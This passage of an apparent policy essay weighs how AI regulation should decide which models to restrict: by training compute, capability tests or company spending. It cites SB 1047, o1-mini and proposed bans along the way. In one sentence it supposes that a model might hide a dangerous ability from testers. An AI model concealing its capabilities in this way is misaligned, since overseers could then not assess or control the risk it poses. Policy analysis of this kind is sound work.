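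Suppose a large study shows that models with a certain laboratory skill double the number of amateurs who can make a pathogen, and a test shows that a new model has the skill and that its safeguards are easy to get around. Officials would have good general evidence about the skill and case-specific evidence about the model. They could plausibly call the model unacceptably dangerous, but it would be much harder to call the risk imminent, since they might not know of anybody planning an attack. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is.

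Anthropic's test would protect careful developers well, but it could resemble the narrow power in the earlier table, which blocks so few careless developers that taking care is worth only $45 million. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies", and it has an interest in how easily the government can block a model.

Any of these powers could become a class-wide restriction in practice if officials treated one company's accident as proof that another company's model was dangerous. The second company might already have fixed the problem that caused the accident, even if its model once had the same problem. Blocking that model anyway would discourage developers from making such repairs. Officials could avoid this by responding to the accident with a demand for a quick test from every company, and then blocking only the models that failed.

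### Counting computation, testing ability or looking at the company

Every practical trigger is over-inclusive, covering some harmless models, and under-inclusive, missing some dangerous ones. Developers can avoid different triggers in different ways.

Computation is relatively easy to check before anybody knows what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often has to use a rough proxy, but they think computation is becoming a worse one. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. For this reason, SB 1047's trigger also included a cost of $100 million. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics also argued that a bill whose threshold nobody could update would miss smaller models trained more efficiently.

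In September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a model called o1 that improved its answers by spending longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan say the bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. A threshold that counts only training computation leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions.

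It isn't always clear what counts as training, either. A developer may use one model to generate data for another, or restart a failed training run. It may also use a covered model to discover a cheaper method, then use that method to train a second model that stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think these questions are unanswerable, but different states could answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training to keep a model just under the threshold.

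A capability test measures something closer to the harm than training compute. If a model can plan a cyberattack, it makes no difference whether its developer used 10²⁵ operations or 10²⁶ to train it. A rule based on the test could still cover capable models whose safeguards work, and it could miss dangerous models if testers overlook an ability or the model hides it. Developers may also avoid looking for dangerous abilities, so the law needs some other trigger to decide which models they must test.

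In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose a capability trigger for the most severe measure, a ban. It would apply to any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Depending on how officials interpreted "a broad range", it might cover models that people already use. Developers couldn't escape the ban by building better safeguards, so it would reward them only for building less capable models. Sanders and Casar might accept that, since they aim to prevent superintelligence, but they would then need general evidence that no safeguard could make superintelligence acceptable.

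Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the company's characteristics, such as its annual spending on AI research or computation. American law already uses triggers like this in finance and insurance, where products change quickly. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI when it released o1-mini, however little computation the model needed. It could also address risks that aren't tied to any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or someone stealing a valuable training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected five to ten American companies to be at the frontier.

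One argument against waiting for a model to show a clearly dangerous property is that regulation is partly meant to help the government recognise such properties when they appear. This is a good reason to use general evidence for reporting duties and inspections, but a weaker reason to use it for restrictions, where the government needs to distinguish careful companies from the others.

A company trigger would miss a small start-up that altered a downloaded model to make it dangerous, and it could burden a large company whose models were all harmless. Revenue is a particularly poor measure. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue, which would exclude a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but hadn't yet sold anything.

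Spending is a better trigger, but a careless definition could penalise spending on safety. Suppose the law covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company that spends $900 million on building models and $150 million on safety would be covered, while a rival that spends $950 million on building models and $10 million on safety would not. Leaving safety spending out of the total would fix this, although companies would then describe a lot of ordinary research as safety work.

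Regulators would also most naturally track behaviour by company. Frontier developers release one model after another, so they are more like the repeat offenders that Enoch and colleagues discuss than like John on a single afternoon. A regulator could begin by inspecting every large developer equally often, then reduce inspections for those that reported problems promptly and fixed them. Companies with good records would then have a reason to maintain them, and those with bad records could earn fewer inspections by behaving better, provided that old incidents counted for less over time.
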